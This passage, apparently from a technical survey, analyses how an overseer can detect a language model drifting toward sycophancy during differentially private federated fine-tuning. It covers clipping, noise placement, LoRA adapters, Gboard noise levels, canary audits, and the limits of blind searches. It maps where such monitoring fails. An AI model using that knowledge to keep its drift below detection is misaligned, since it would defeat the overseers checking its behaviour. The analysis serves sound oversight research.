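Clipping changes the average's angle to the first axis from 47 degrees to 8 degrees. It reduces the component along v by a factor of 37 and the other component by a factor of about five. If a third client sends the same update as client 2, clipping changes the total along v from 6.8 to −0.4, so the clipped updates make the model less sycophantic, while the original ones would have made it more so.

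The model learns from the clipped updates, so their sum still accurately shows the overseer how the model is changing. It is a poorer guide to how the model would have changed without clipping. For example, clipping reduces the influence of a chatbot's heaviest users if they produce the longest updates and reward flattery most, but it increases the relative weight of flattery if the push toward it comes from many clients with short updates.

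### Choosing and changing C

If C is too high, the noise drowns out the updates, and if it is too low, clipping discards much of what the clients learned. A value that works well at the start tends to become too high later, because updates shrink as the model improves. Finding C by trial and error on clients' data also uses up some of the privacy budget.

DP-LAC adapts C during training. The server measures the model's loss, a score of its errors, on public data after each round. If L_t is the loss after round t, the rule is

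C_t = C_{t−1} × min(1, L_{t−1}/L_{t−2}).

C falls from 8 to 7.2 when the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.72, and doesn't change when the loss rises. The rule doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because it needs no further information from clients.

The clients help choose the first clipping norm. Each one trains on its own data, tries several norms with simulated noise, and finds the one whose loss is closest to the loss without clipping or noise. It then reports the nearest entry in a fixed list of norms. The server counts the reports for each entry, adds noise to the counts, and picks the entry with the highest count.

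Mehmood and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, using LoRA and 1,000 clients. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, DP-LAC reached 67.7% accuracy at ε = 2, 78.1% at ε = 4 and 86.4% at ε = 8, compared with 92.3% without privacy. The best of the tuned competing methods reached 68.8% at ε = 4. When DP-LAC started from a norm chosen by a search without privacy, instead of its private first guess, its accuracy at ε = 4 rose from 78.1% to 86.8%.

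Adaptive clipping can also fail. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, tried a method that privately estimates the median update length. For the British English model in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, the estimate settled near 5. The German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. The team used a fixed C for the final models.

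The noise scales with C, so when C falls from 8 to 4, the noise on each parameter halves, and a push of the same absolute length along v becomes twice as large relative to the noise. An overseer who compares rounds therefore needs a record of C, and also needs to know whether clients clip the whole update at once or clip parts of it separately. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair of LoRA matrices its own threshold, in centralised training. Clipping parts separately can change the direction of even a single update, because it shortens some layers more than others.

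### Who adds the noise

Each client can add the full noise (local) or a small share of it (distributed), or the server can add the noise after summing the updates (central). The table gives the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter in the running example, with 1,000 clients and C = z = 1.

| Arrangement | Added by each client | Present in the sum | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
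| Local | 1 | 31.6 | Noisy updates, or only their sum if clients also use secure aggregation |
| Distributed | 0.032 | 1 | The noisy sum |
| Central | 0 | 1, once the server adds it | The exact sum |

Local noise protects clients from a server they do not trust. Each message has to be private by itself, so the total noise is much higher. Independent noise from 1,000 clients adds up to √1000 ≈ 31.6 times the noise from one. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that the reported privacy budget then depends heavily on where one measures it. In this example, the same noise gives ε ≈ 5.3 for one client's message and ε ≈ 0.15 for the sum.

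With distributed noise, clients together add as much noise as a central server would, so they don't need to trust the server. *FP-Fed* (2023) explains that each client adds a little noise and encrypts its update so that the server can decrypt only the total of the updates. A single client's share of the noise, 0.032, would barely protect its update, so this method depends on secure aggregation or similar encryption.

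With central noise, the clients trust the server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes the server as ensuring that only privatised results reach the engineer or analyst. *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (2026) likewise defines the protection as against outside observers of the released models. **An overseer working inside the server therefore sees the exact sum and can measure its component along v without the noise**, which limits only those who receive the release. But the overseer would have to be careful about publishing its measurements, because the privacy guarantee does not cover numbers calculated from the exact sum.

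Xu and colleagues used this arrangement at Google to train two Gboard models, one for American English and one for Spanish in Spain, with secure aggregation and central noise. The server received the sum, accurate up to rounding, and then added the noise. Their software does not store the noiseless state, so an overseer would have to measure the sum while it was still in memory. From stored copies of the model, an overseer could recover only noisy sums.

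A newer Google system hides the exact sum from an overseer at the company running the training, as well as from outsiders. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a server's hardware. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt the data there. Such a program computes the updates, sums them and adds the noise inside the protected hardware, and the company sees only what the program releases. The overseer may not even get a noisy sum for each round, because a program can, for example, release the model only once every ten rounds.

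### How long is the noise?

When the overseer sees the sum with noise added, the noise is much longer than the shift caused by the behaviour. In the running example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on each of 10 million parameters, so its length is about √10,000,000 ≈ 3,162. If all thousand clients carry the behaviour, they shift the sum by 10 along v, so the noise is about 316 times longer than the shift. It is also more than three times longer than the sum of all the updates could be, since 1,000 updates of length 1 add up to a length of at most 1,000.

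This comparison does not settle whether the overseer can detect the shift. The noise is long because it has a small component in each of 10 million independent directions, and almost all of them are at right angles to v. An overseer who knows v can ignore those directions. Along v itself, the variance of the noise is

z²C² × (v₁² + v₂² + … ) = z²C²,

because v has length 1. The standard deviation along v is therefore 1, however many parameters the model has. The shift of 10 is ten times that, while the shift of 0.1 from ten carriers is only a tenth of it.

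### Noise inside a LoRA product

An adapter complicates matters because the model uses the product of two matrices. If E₁ is the noise in B and E₂ is the noise in A, the model receives

(B + E₁)(A + E₂) = BA + BE₂ + E₁A + E₁E₂.

Suppose B and A are single numbers, 0.5 and 1, and the noise added to them is 0.1 and −0.2. The correct product is 0.5, but the model receives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The error is the sum of two cross terms, −0.1 and 0.1, which cancel here, and a noise-times-noise term of −0.02. With full matrices, the cross terms depend on the current values of A and B. The noise-times-noise term does not follow a Gaussian distribution, and it quadruples when the noise in both factors doubles.

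*Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the noise-times-noise term, E₁E₂, with the noise from training the full matrix. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 and noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.99, the term was about three times as large. Each entry of E₁E₂ is a sum of r products, where r is the rank, and has a standard deviation of σ²√r. Full training gives each entry a standard deviation of σ, so the ratio is σ√r, or 0.99 × √8 ≈ 2.8.

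The same formula shows that averaging over many clients makes the ratio much smaller. In the running example, the server divides the noise by 1,000, so σ is 0.001 and the ratio is only about 0.003 in a single round. But independent noise accumulates over rounds, and after 500 rounds σ is about 0.022. If the entries of A are typically around 0.01, the accumulated noise in A is larger than A's original values, and the noise-times-noise term exceeds the cross term E₁A. *DEeR* (2024) reports an experiment on medical images with 12 clients in which the cross terms also grew steadily over the rounds, and faster when ε was smaller.

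This is more of a problem for the model's quality than for an overseer's measurement. The server adds the noise to the entries of B and A, where it is still Gaussian and equally strong in every direction. An overseer should therefore measure the component along v in those entries, without first multiplying the matrices.

### Freezing, alternating and FedASK

Sun and colleagues solve this by freezing A at its random starting values and training only B. The model then receives (B + E₁)A = BA + E₁A, which has no noise-times-noise term. If the two matrices are the same size, freezing A also halves the number of trained parameters, which reduces the norm of the noise vector in the running example from 3,162 to 2,236.

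Freezing A limits the adapter to changes that A allows. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) found that freezing generally lowered accuracy compared with full fine-tuning, although it helped in some private settings. Liu and colleagues keep both matrices trainable and alternate between them during each client's local training, so that only one receives noise at a time. They also offer an optional filter that smooths the noisy values across neighbouring entries. An overseer would have to account for this filter, because smoothed noise is stronger in some directions than in others and may no longer have a standard deviation of zC along v.

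In *DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), each client clips the factors B and A separately and adds noise to both before sending them. The server stacks the clients' matrices, which gives the exact sum of their noisy products. Stacking requires each client's matrices separately, so secure aggregation that reveals only a sum would prevent it. An overseer would therefore see individual updates, though noisy ones. The variance of the noise in the product rose in proportion to the rank, from 37.88 at rank 8 to 605.82 at rank 128.

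They fine-tuned the open model Llama-2-7B with ε = 25 and a clipping norm of 0.1. When they trained with ordinary averaging, accuracy fell from 44.64% to 42.45% on the knowledge test MMLU, and from 38.09% to 22.73% on CRASS, a test of reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances. Most of the CRASS scores are multiples of 1/44, which suggests the test had only 44 questions, but accuracy fell with all seven training methods they tried. An ε of 25 is a very weak privacy guarantee, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion. The standard proof for the formula they use to set the noise also covers only ε below 1.

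*Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FedASK, which avoids having to either add noise to both factors or freeze one. In each round, each client trains B with noise and leaves A unchanged. The clients then multiply their products BA by a shared random matrix and send the much smaller results, which the server adds up. The server uses this sum to find the directions the combined update occupies. The clients send a second summary along those directions, and the server uses the total to calculate a new B and a new A. Both factors therefore change from round to round, although no client adds noise to A. The server needs only sums at both stages, so the method could in principle run under secure aggregation.

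On Llama-2-7B, FedASK scored 45.80% on MMLU at ε = 1, compared with 46.15% without privacy. Accuracy dropped much more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a 13-billion-parameter model fell from 50% to 22.7% at ε = 1 and reached only 27.7% at ε = 6. Competing methods scored lower, between 12.2% and 16.1% at ε = 1. MMLU is probably the more lenient test, because a model acquires most of the knowledge it needs before fine-tuning. FedASK's ε applies to a single data point and DP-LAC's to a whole client, so FedASK's ε of 1 is not simply stricter than DP-LAC's ε of 2.

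### Noise levels in Google's keyboard

Gboard provides noise levels from a system in everyday use. Its word-suggestion models are far smaller than chatbots, but the largest that Daly and colleagues have trained in the new system has 10 million parameters, as many as the adapter in the running example.

| Setting | Clients per round (n) | Noise multiplier (z) | z/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard models, 2023 | 6,500 | 7 | 0.0011 |
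| English model, older system | 6,500 | 7.38 | 0.0011 |
| English model, new system | 6,500 | 5.16 | 0.0008 |
| Running example | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0010 |

The last column shows the noise in the average update as a fraction of C, which largely determines how well the model learns. Xu and colleagues found that 500 clients with z = 0.54 gave about the same accuracy as 6,500 clients with z = 7. The running example is realistic by this measure. Research on adapters sometimes uses much less noise, as in the speech-model experiments mentioned above, where z was 0.1.

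A larger round affects widespread and rare behaviours differently. If all 6,500 clients push by 0.01 × C along v, the total is 65 × C against noise of 7 × C, a ratio of 9.3, close to the running example's 10. Ten carriers would still contribute only 0.1 × C, so their ratio to the noise would be one seventh of what it was in the running example.

For seven of the 2023 models, Xu and colleagues report ε between 5.13 and 9.56 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The new system gives stronger privacy with less noise because it collects the data first and can space out each phone's contributions. Over 5,000 rounds, a phone took part at most three times, compared with eight in the older system. The new system met a target of ρ = 0.232 (ε ≈ 4.9 at the same δ) with z = 5.16, while the older one would have needed z = 9.54.

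Gboard's noise multipliers are not directly comparable with the running example's, because Gboard's noise is not independent from round to round. Xu and colleagues trained with DP-FTRL, which adds noise to the running total of all updates so far. In its basic form, it attaches noise to blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. The total after 1,000 rounds combines six blocks (512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8), so its noise is √6 ≈ 2.4 times that of one block. Independent noise in every round would have added up to √1000 ≈ 32 times that of one block. Each update counts in about eleven blocks, which weakens the privacy guarantee for every participation at a given z. But a slow drift that continues for hundreds of rounds stands out much more clearly than it would from independent noise with the same multiplier of 7.

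## How weak can a known behavioural direction be and still be detected?

An overseer who knows v can compute the noisy sum's component along v and check whether it is higher than noise alone would make it. In one round of the running example, this test would usually miss a hundred carriers but would almost certainly detect a thousand.

### One round, one number

Let Y be the noisy sum. The overseer computes its component along v and divides by zC, the standard deviation of the noise in that direction:

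x = (v · Y) / (zC).

Suppose for now that clients without the behaviour contribute nothing along v. If there are no carriers, x is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If k clients each push by a × C, the spread stays the same and the mean rises to

s = k·a·C / (z·C) = k·a/z.

This is the detection index. C cancels because the pushes and the noise both scale with it.

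The overseer raises an alarm when x exceeds a threshold. The threshold determines the false-positive rate, which is how often the alarm would go off without any carriers. For a rate of 1% the threshold is 2.33. When there are carriers, the probability of an alarm is

true-positive rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For a hundred carriers, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, adding s = 1 gives −1.33, and Φ(−1.33) is about 9%.

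| Carriers (k) | Detection index (s) | Detected, at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.03% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 9.2% |
| 361 | 3.61 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | almost always |

One carrier raises the chance of an alarm from 1% to 1.03%, so an alarm is practically no evidence that a single carrier is present. With a thousand carriers, the test would miss them about once in 100 trillion rounds.

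No other test of the same sum does better. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best way to choose between two fully specified possibilities is to compare how probable the data are under each. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so this comparison depends only on the sum's component along v. *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) uses the same test to look for one planted client in a noisy sum. An overseer who doesn't know v has a much harder task because they can't ignore the other directions.

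### Why the guarantee hides one client but not a shared habit

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define privacy as a limit on tests of this kind. Under their definition, a procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if detecting a change in one person's data is at least as hard as telling a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 from a draw from one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. At a false-positive rate α, the lowest possible rate of misses is then

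Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

Subtracting this from 1 gives the true-positive rate above, with μ in place of s. So μ is the highest detection index that any test can achieve against one client.

Dong and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise achieves this guarantee if its standard deviation is 1/μ times the largest change that one person can cause. Adding or removing a client changes the sum by at most C, and the noise has standard deviation zC, so μ = 1/z, which is 1 in the running example. At a 1% false-positive rate, an observer can then detect one client's participation in a round at most 9.2% of the time, even if the client's whole update points in a direction the observer knows. Dong and colleagues call a μ of 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline, and 3 basically non-private, because at 3 an observer could keep both error rates at 7%. For μ = 1, their exact conversion gives ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵,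 compared with 5.3 from the zCDP formula.

The value of μ also depends on what counts as a change. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) explains that replacing a client can turn a contribution of +C into one of −C, a change of 2C. With the same noise, μ is then twice what it would be for a change of C.

For a group of k clients, μ becomes kμ. In the running example, μ is therefore 100 for a group of a hundred clients and 1,000 for all of them. Dong and colleagues say that even a μ of 6 guarantees almost no privacy, so the guarantee doesn't usefully limit what an overseer may learn about a habit that a hundred clients share.

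A hundred carriers are still hard to detect, because most of each update concerns other things. If the behaviour's share of each update is a = 0.01, the signal is only that fraction of the group limit of 100, so s = 0.01 × 100 = 1. The privacy guarantee would allow far better detection with a stronger signal.

Larger rounds make the behaviour easier for the overseer to detect without exposing individual clients further. If 10% of clients carry the behaviour and z stays at 1, s is 1 in a round of 1,000 clients and 10 in a round of 10,000. The limit for a single client is 1 in both rounds.

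### Adding up rounds

If the behaviour persists, the overseer can add the components along v from several rounds. Over T rounds the pushes add up to T·k·a·C, while independent noise grows only to √T·z·C, so

s = √T × k·a/z.

With a hundred carriers per round, not necessarily the same clients each time, s reaches 5 after 25 rounds, and the overseer detects them 99.6% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate. The privacy guarantee weakens at the same rate as s grows. Dong and colleagues show that the μ values of successive rounds combine as √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …), which is √T × μ for T rounds with equal μ.

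To detect the behaviour 90% of the time, an overseer needs about

T = (3.61 × z/(k·a))²

rounds. That is 13 rounds for a hundred carriers, 1,300 for ten and 130,000 for one. Even a long run on phones, of up to 10,000 rounds, would therefore reveal ten carriers per round but not one.

Two stored copies of the model are enough for this test if v stays fixed and the server adds the plain average each round. If v changes during training, the overseer has to measure each round's update along that round's v and add the results.

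Adding updates across rounds is a poor way to detect a behaviour that appears only briefly. If a behaviour has s = 5 in one round and is absent from the next 24, adding all 25 rounds reduces s to 1. The overseer can instead test each round separately, but 500 tests with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about five false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the whole run at 1% raises the threshold from 2.33 to about 4.1 standard deviations.

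### Noise that cancels over time

DP-FTRL, which Google used for Gboard, is a matrix mechanism, a method that makes the noise in one round depend on the noise in earlier rounds. In a simple example from Pillutla and colleagues, the noise in each round is a fresh random draw minus a fraction λ of the previous round's draw. With λ = 0.9, the total noise after 25 rounds contains the last draw in full but only a tenth of each earlier one.

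This cancellation would let an observer use later rounds to remove part of the noise from an earlier one, so the draws need a larger standard deviation than without it. For 25 rounds and λ = 0.9, the standard deviation has to be 2.29 times as high to give the same protection to a client that takes part once.

An overseer who knows λ can remove the correlation. If xₜ is the component along v in round t, the overseer keeps a running score

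yₜ = xₜ + 0.9 × yₜ₋₁.

The noise in these scores is independent from round to round. The overseer then weights each score by the shift the behaviour would cause in it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding test for an artificial update that enters in one round. The table shows s for a hundred carriers and z = 1.

| Behaviour and test | Independent noise | Correlated noise (λ = 0.9) |
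|---|---|---|
| Push in round 1 only, using that round's sum | 1 | 0.44 |
| Push in round 1 only, using all rounds | 1 | 1 |
| Push in all 25 rounds, using the final total | 5 | 9.8 |
| Push in all 25 rounds, using the weighted scores | 5 | 15.5 |

Correlated noise hides a change made in a single round only if the overseer looks at that round alone. It makes a steady drift across rounds two to three times easier to detect.

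Better choices of correlation increase this advantage. Pillutla and colleagues report that, when each client takes part only once, the best mechanisms keep the noise in the running total of n rounds to at most about 1 + ln(n)/π times the noise of one independent round, compared with √n times for independent noise. For 500 rounds, that is at most 3.0 instead of 22.4. Ten carriers per round would then give an s of at least 16.8, compared with 2.2 under independent noise. In a 40-step example that Pillutla and colleagues simulated, correlated noise raised the average error for individual steps from 1.10 to 1.70 but lowered the error in the running total from 6.02 to 2.34.

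Developers choose these mechanisms because a more accurate running total produces a better model, and that accuracy also helps the overseer.

### Clients who differ

So far, clients without the behaviour have contributed nothing along v, but real ones push in both directions. Let τ be the standard deviation of one client's component along v, as a fraction of C. For n independent clients, the detection index in one round becomes

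s = k·a / √(z² + n·τ²).

With 100 carriers in a round of 1,000, a τ of 0.01 lowers s only from 1 to 0.95, but a τ of 0.05 lowers it to 0.53. In the second case, variation between clients exceeds the privacy noise. Adding clients then helps less, because the variation grows with √n.

This variation remains even when an overseer inside the server sees the exact sum. With no privacy noise (z = 0), a hundred carriers and τ = 0.01, s is 3.2, and the overseer detects the behaviour in about 80% of rounds. Removing the noise therefore helps greatly but doesn't make detection certain.

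An overseer could estimate the variation between users from public data. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, do this for a system that collects users' votes on candidate texts instead of model updates. They add the variation estimated from a public sample to the known variance of the privacy noise, and measure a planted user's signal against the total. The estimate becomes less accurate the more the real users differ from the public sample.

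### Harmless drift

Random variation averages out over many rounds, but a constant drift does not. Training a chatbot to be warmer or to give longer answers may move it along v in every round without making it endorse more false claims. If the overseer knew the exact size of this drift, it could subtract it. Let d be the standard deviation of the overseer's error in estimating the drift of the sum per round, as a fraction of C. If the error is the same in every round, then after T rounds, leaving out variation between clients,

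s = T·k·a / √(T·z² + T²·d²).

As T increases, s approaches k·a/d. For a hundred carriers and d = 0.5, s is 1.86 after 25 rounds and 1.99 after 500. It never exceeds 2, so the overseer detects the behaviour at most 37% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate.

An error of 0.5 in the sum is 0.0005 per client in a round of 1,000. Drift of about this size can arise by chance. If all 1,000 clients learned the same unrelated task and sent identical updates of the maximum length, 1, their sum would have a length of 1,000. In 10 million dimensions, a vector that long typically has a component of about 0.3 along any fixed direction.

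Over a long run, this is probably a more serious limit than the privacy noise. The overseer can reduce d by training the same model on public data without the behaviour and measuring how far it drifts, but the clients' data will differ from the public data in ways the overseer can't see. A large component along v is therefore a reason to test the model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the model has become sycophantic.

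### Estimating v

The overseer also has to estimate v. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions (not the privacy parameter ρ in zCDP). Only ρ × k·a·C of the push lies along the estimated direction, but the noise there is as strong as in any other direction. The detection index therefore falls from s to ρ × s. Getting it back to s takes 1/ρ² times as many rounds, or four times as many when ρ is 0.5. The error in the estimate may also line up with something else the model is learning, which adds to the harmless drift.

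An overseer could estimate v by simulating clients. Maddock and colleagues build mock clients from a pool of public examples and compute each one's clipped update from the current shared model. They use these updates to design an example whose effect stands out from normal training, and an overseer could adapt the method to find a behavioural direction. One group of mock clients would train on conversations that reward agreement with false claims, and another on the same prompts with corrections rewarded instead. The overseer would average the updates in each group, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1. PROLIN's linear detector learns its weights from simulated updates in a similar way.

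The accuracy depends on how strongly the mock clients show the behaviour. Suppose each group has m clients, the first group pushes by a along v, the second doesn't push along v at all, and the rest of each update is independent and has a length of about 1. Then

ρ ≈ a / √(a² + 2/m).

| Push of each mock client (a) | Clients in each group (m) | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 0.71 |
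| 0.3 | 100 | 0.90 |

A hundred heavily sycophantic mock clients give a better estimate of the direction than 20,000 realistic ones. But this assumes that exaggerated flattery moves the parameters in the same direction as the mild flattery of real users, which may not be true. Public data may also be a poor match for the clients' data. Maddock and colleagues took their public data from the test sets of the same datasets their clients used, a closer match than most overseers could expect.

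A direction that changes behaviour strongly may not be the best one for detection. Yang and colleagues estimated a sycophancy direction from differences between average activations and combined all the layers into one vector. Without rescaling, late layers dominated when they added this vector to the model, and strong steering made the model repeat a single token. After they rescaled the layers, the vector changed sycophancy more than their single-layer method did on every model. Such rescaling would be a mistake for detection because the privacy noise is equally strong on every parameter, so the overseer should use the direction in which carriers move the parameters.

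### Measuring the limit with canaries

Privacy researchers have tested how visible one client is by inserting canaries, which are known artificial contributions. In *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) give each canary client an update in a random direction, scaled to the full clipping norm. After training, they compute the cosine between each canary and the model. Cosines for canaries that took no part in training are close to zero and follow a known Gaussian distribution. The higher the cosines for canaries that did take part, the more an observer can learn from the model about a single client. The researchers estimate ε from the difference between the two distributions.

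Random directions in millions of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other and to everything the model learns, so the method doesn't require separate directions for real clients. Andrew and colleagues first checked the method on a single noisy sum with a known privacy loss. With a million dimensions and true ε values of 10, 3 and 1, the average estimates were 10.0, 2.96 and 0.99.

They then trained a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. Training ran for 2,048 rounds of 167 clients, and each of the 341,000 clients took part once. They added 1,000 canaries, which lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In one analysis, the auditor saw every round's update and used each canary's highest cosine across all rounds. In the other, the auditor saw only the final model.

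| Noise multiplier (z) | Theoretical ε | Estimated ε, all updates | Estimated ε, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

Andrew and colleagues warn that these estimates are not formal bounds, and one of them exceeds the theoretical maximum. Even so, the estimates clearly show that at the two lower noise levels, an auditor who sees every update can easily recognise individual canaries, but one who sees only the final model can learn far less about them.

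The detection index accounts for most of this. A canary shifts the final model by C, and 2,048 rounds of noise add up to a standard deviation of about 45 × zC. At z = 0.0496, dividing the shift by the noise gives s ≈ 0.45, which corresponds to ε ≈ 2.0 under the conversion by Dong and colleagues, close to the measured 1.97. At the highest noise level, the same calculation gives ε ≈ 0.4, compared with the measured 0.57. The calculation ignores changes in the clipping norm during training, so an exact match would be surprising.

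The index may also explain why the estimate from all updates drops so sharply at z = 0.2317. In its own round, a canary is 4.3 standard deviations above zero. But the auditor doesn't know which round that is, and the highest of 2,048 random draws is usually about 3.4 standard deviations above zero. The theoretical ε of 30 assumes an observer who knows the round.

Andrew and colleagues also inserted each canary one, two, four or eight times. The estimate from the final model rose steeply with the number of insertions at every noise level, as the index predicts, because eight identical updates of size C add up to 8C while the total noise stays the same. A hospital that takes part in many rounds is therefore much more visible in the final model than a phone that takes part once.

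These results apply to a contribution made once, which later noise obscures. An overseer who has only the final model may still detect a drift that continues throughout training, because its total in that model has s = √T × k·a/z when the noise is independent.

### Later audits

Later audits have mostly tried to extract more evidence from one training run. An influential early method counts correct guesses about whether each canary took part, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes its results as loose. Agrawal and colleagues improve on it by using the canaries' scores directly instead of reducing them to guesses. They measure each step's noisy update along the canary's direction and add up the results, just as an overseer would with v.

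The main experiment used centralised training on small photographs, with 2,500 steps and 5,000 canaries. At a theoretical ε of 8, it showed with 95% confidence that the true ε was at least about 6.7. Two earlier methods gave lower bounds of only 4.7 and 3.3. The experiment also demonstrates the √T rule. With a noise multiplier of 2.62 and an 8.2% chance of using a canary at each step, the average detection index per step is only 0.03, but after 2,500 steps it is about 1.6.

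These methods still fail under stronger noise. For a similar image model, *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports lower bounds close to zero at ε = 1 for every type of canary it tried. At ε = 10, canaries designed for the purpose did clearly better than random or mislabelled images. Results varied considerably between runs at every privacy level.

### From canaries to behaviours

A canary is much easier to detect than a behaviour. It uses the full clipping norm, so its behaviour share is 1, while a carrier in the running example has a share of 0.01, so it takes a hundred carriers in the same round to equal one canary. At Andrew and colleagues' highest noise level, a canary has an index of 4.3 in its own round, and a single carrier would have 0.043. At the running example's z of 1, even a canary would have an index of only 1.

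Canaries also avoid the problem of harmless drift. Agrawal and colleagues compared the scores of canaries left out of training with simulations containing only privacy noise, and found that the real training data made no measurable contribution to the scores. Each of their canaries changes a single parameter that the auditor picks. An overseer can't choose v this way, because the behaviour determines it, and ordinary training may well move the model along v.

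Contributions from realistic data are harder to detect than artificial ones. Maddock and colleagues required each canary to be a training example instead of an arbitrary update, and measured a privacy loss per round four to five times lower than the theoretical limit. Aketi and colleagues compared planted users with ordinary reviews or tweets to planted users with random strings. The best attacks established an ε of at least 0.56 to 0.68 for the ordinary users and about 1.1 for the artificial ones, compared with a theoretical ε of 1.695. Sycophantic clients resemble the ordinary users, since their updates come from real conversations and overlap with other clients' updates. An overseer who calibrates a test with canaries should therefore treat the result as the best case for a single client, and multiply it by k·a to estimate how visible k carriers would be.

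## What can be found when the direction is not known in advance?

The test for a known direction works only for behaviours that somebody has thought of. A blind search looks for any unusual change in the noisy sum, but is far less sensitive. If all thousand clients in the running example push along v, an overseer who knows v almost always detects the push in one round, while a blind search of the same sum finds nothing.

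### The length of the sum

An overseer who doesn't know which direction to look in can still measure the length of the noisy sum. Noise alone has a predictable length, so a clearly longer sum must contain something else.

Let D be the number of trained parameters and Y the noisy sum. After division by zC, a sum of pure noise consists of D independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation 1. The squared length

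Q = ‖Y‖² / (zC)²

then has an average of D and a standard deviation of √(2D). A shift with detection index s raises the average by s², so the excess, counted in standard deviations, is

s² / √(2D).

With 10 million parameters, the standard deviation of Q, √(2D), is about 4,472. A thousand carriers give s = 10, which adds 100 to Q, or 0.022 standard deviations. This raises the length of the sum from 3,162.28 to 3,162.29, while chance moves it by about 0.7 in either direction.

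An excess of three standard deviations requires an s of about 116. If a thousand carriers push in the same direction every round and the overseer adds up the sums, s grows with the square root of the number of rounds and reaches 116 after about 134 rounds. With a hundred carriers it takes about 13,400 rounds, more than even a long run on phones. The overseer has to add the sums before measuring the length. If it instead measured the squared length of each round's sum and added those up, a thousand carriers would take 18,000 rounds to detect, because squared lengths don't record direction.

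A more sophisticated test would not help much. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) explain in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* that the squared-length test has the best worst-case power against shifts of a given size in an unknown direction, and show that this test becomes useless as s²/√D approaches zero. Training fewer parameters helps only slightly, because the required s grows with the fourth root of D. Freezing A halves D but lowers the required s only from 116 to 97.

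### Ordinary learning also triggers the test

These figures assume that the model learns nothing else, which is never true of a useful training run. Suppose that all n clients send updates of length 1 and that the average cosine between two of them is c. With C = z = 1, the squared length of their sum without noise is

n + n(n − 1)c.

For 1,000 clients and c = 0.0125, this is about 13,500, enough to exceed three standard deviations in a single round. Clients learning the same task will probably agree at least that much, so the overseer could conclude from the alarm only that training is working.

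Subtracting a prediction made from public data would help only if the prediction were very accurate. If ordinary learning adds a vector of length 500 to the sum and the prediction has a cosine of 0.95 with that vector, even the best-scaled prediction leaves a remainder of length 156, which would trigger the alarm by itself.

### A list of candidate directions

Suppose instead that the overseer has a list of M directions, one for each behaviour it worries about. It computes the sum's component along each direction and checks the highest. Even if the sum is pure noise, the highest of M components is typically about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above zero, so the alarm threshold has to rise with M, though very slowly. The table shows the s required for a 90% chance of detection when the chance of any false alarm is 1%, and how long a hundred carriers per round would take to reach it.

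| What the overseer has | s required | Rounds with a hundred carriers |
|---|---|---|
| The right direction | 3.6 | 13 |
| 100 candidates | 5.0 | 25 |
| 10,000 candidates | 6.0 | 37 |
| 1 million candidates | 6.9 | 48 |
| 10 million candidates | 7.3 | 53 |
| No candidates (squared length) | 127 | 16,100 |

Testing ten million candidates, one for each of the model's trained parameters, takes only about four times as many rounds as testing one. Arias-Castro and colleagues make the same comparison for a change that affects one unknown parameter out of p. Checking each parameter separately works once the change is around √(2 ln p), while the squared-length test needs a change of about p^¼. For 10 million parameters, these thresholds are about 5.7 and 56.

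An overseer can detect a weaker signal with a list of directions fixed before seeing the sum, because noise rarely lines up with a direction chosen in advance. An open search chooses the direction after seeing the sum, so it can choose the sum's own direction. The noisy sum has a component of about 3,162 standard deviations in that direction whether or not any client is sycophantic.

Adding similar candidates raises the detection threshold even less. *On combinatorial testing problems* (2009) shows that a test based on the highest score works once the signal exceeds the expected maximum of the noise scores by a fixed margin. Ten estimates of the sycophancy direction, made from different sets of prompts, would have nearly the same noise scores, so their expected maximum would be lower than that of ten unrelated directions. An overseer can therefore include several estimates of the direction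 for each behaviour.

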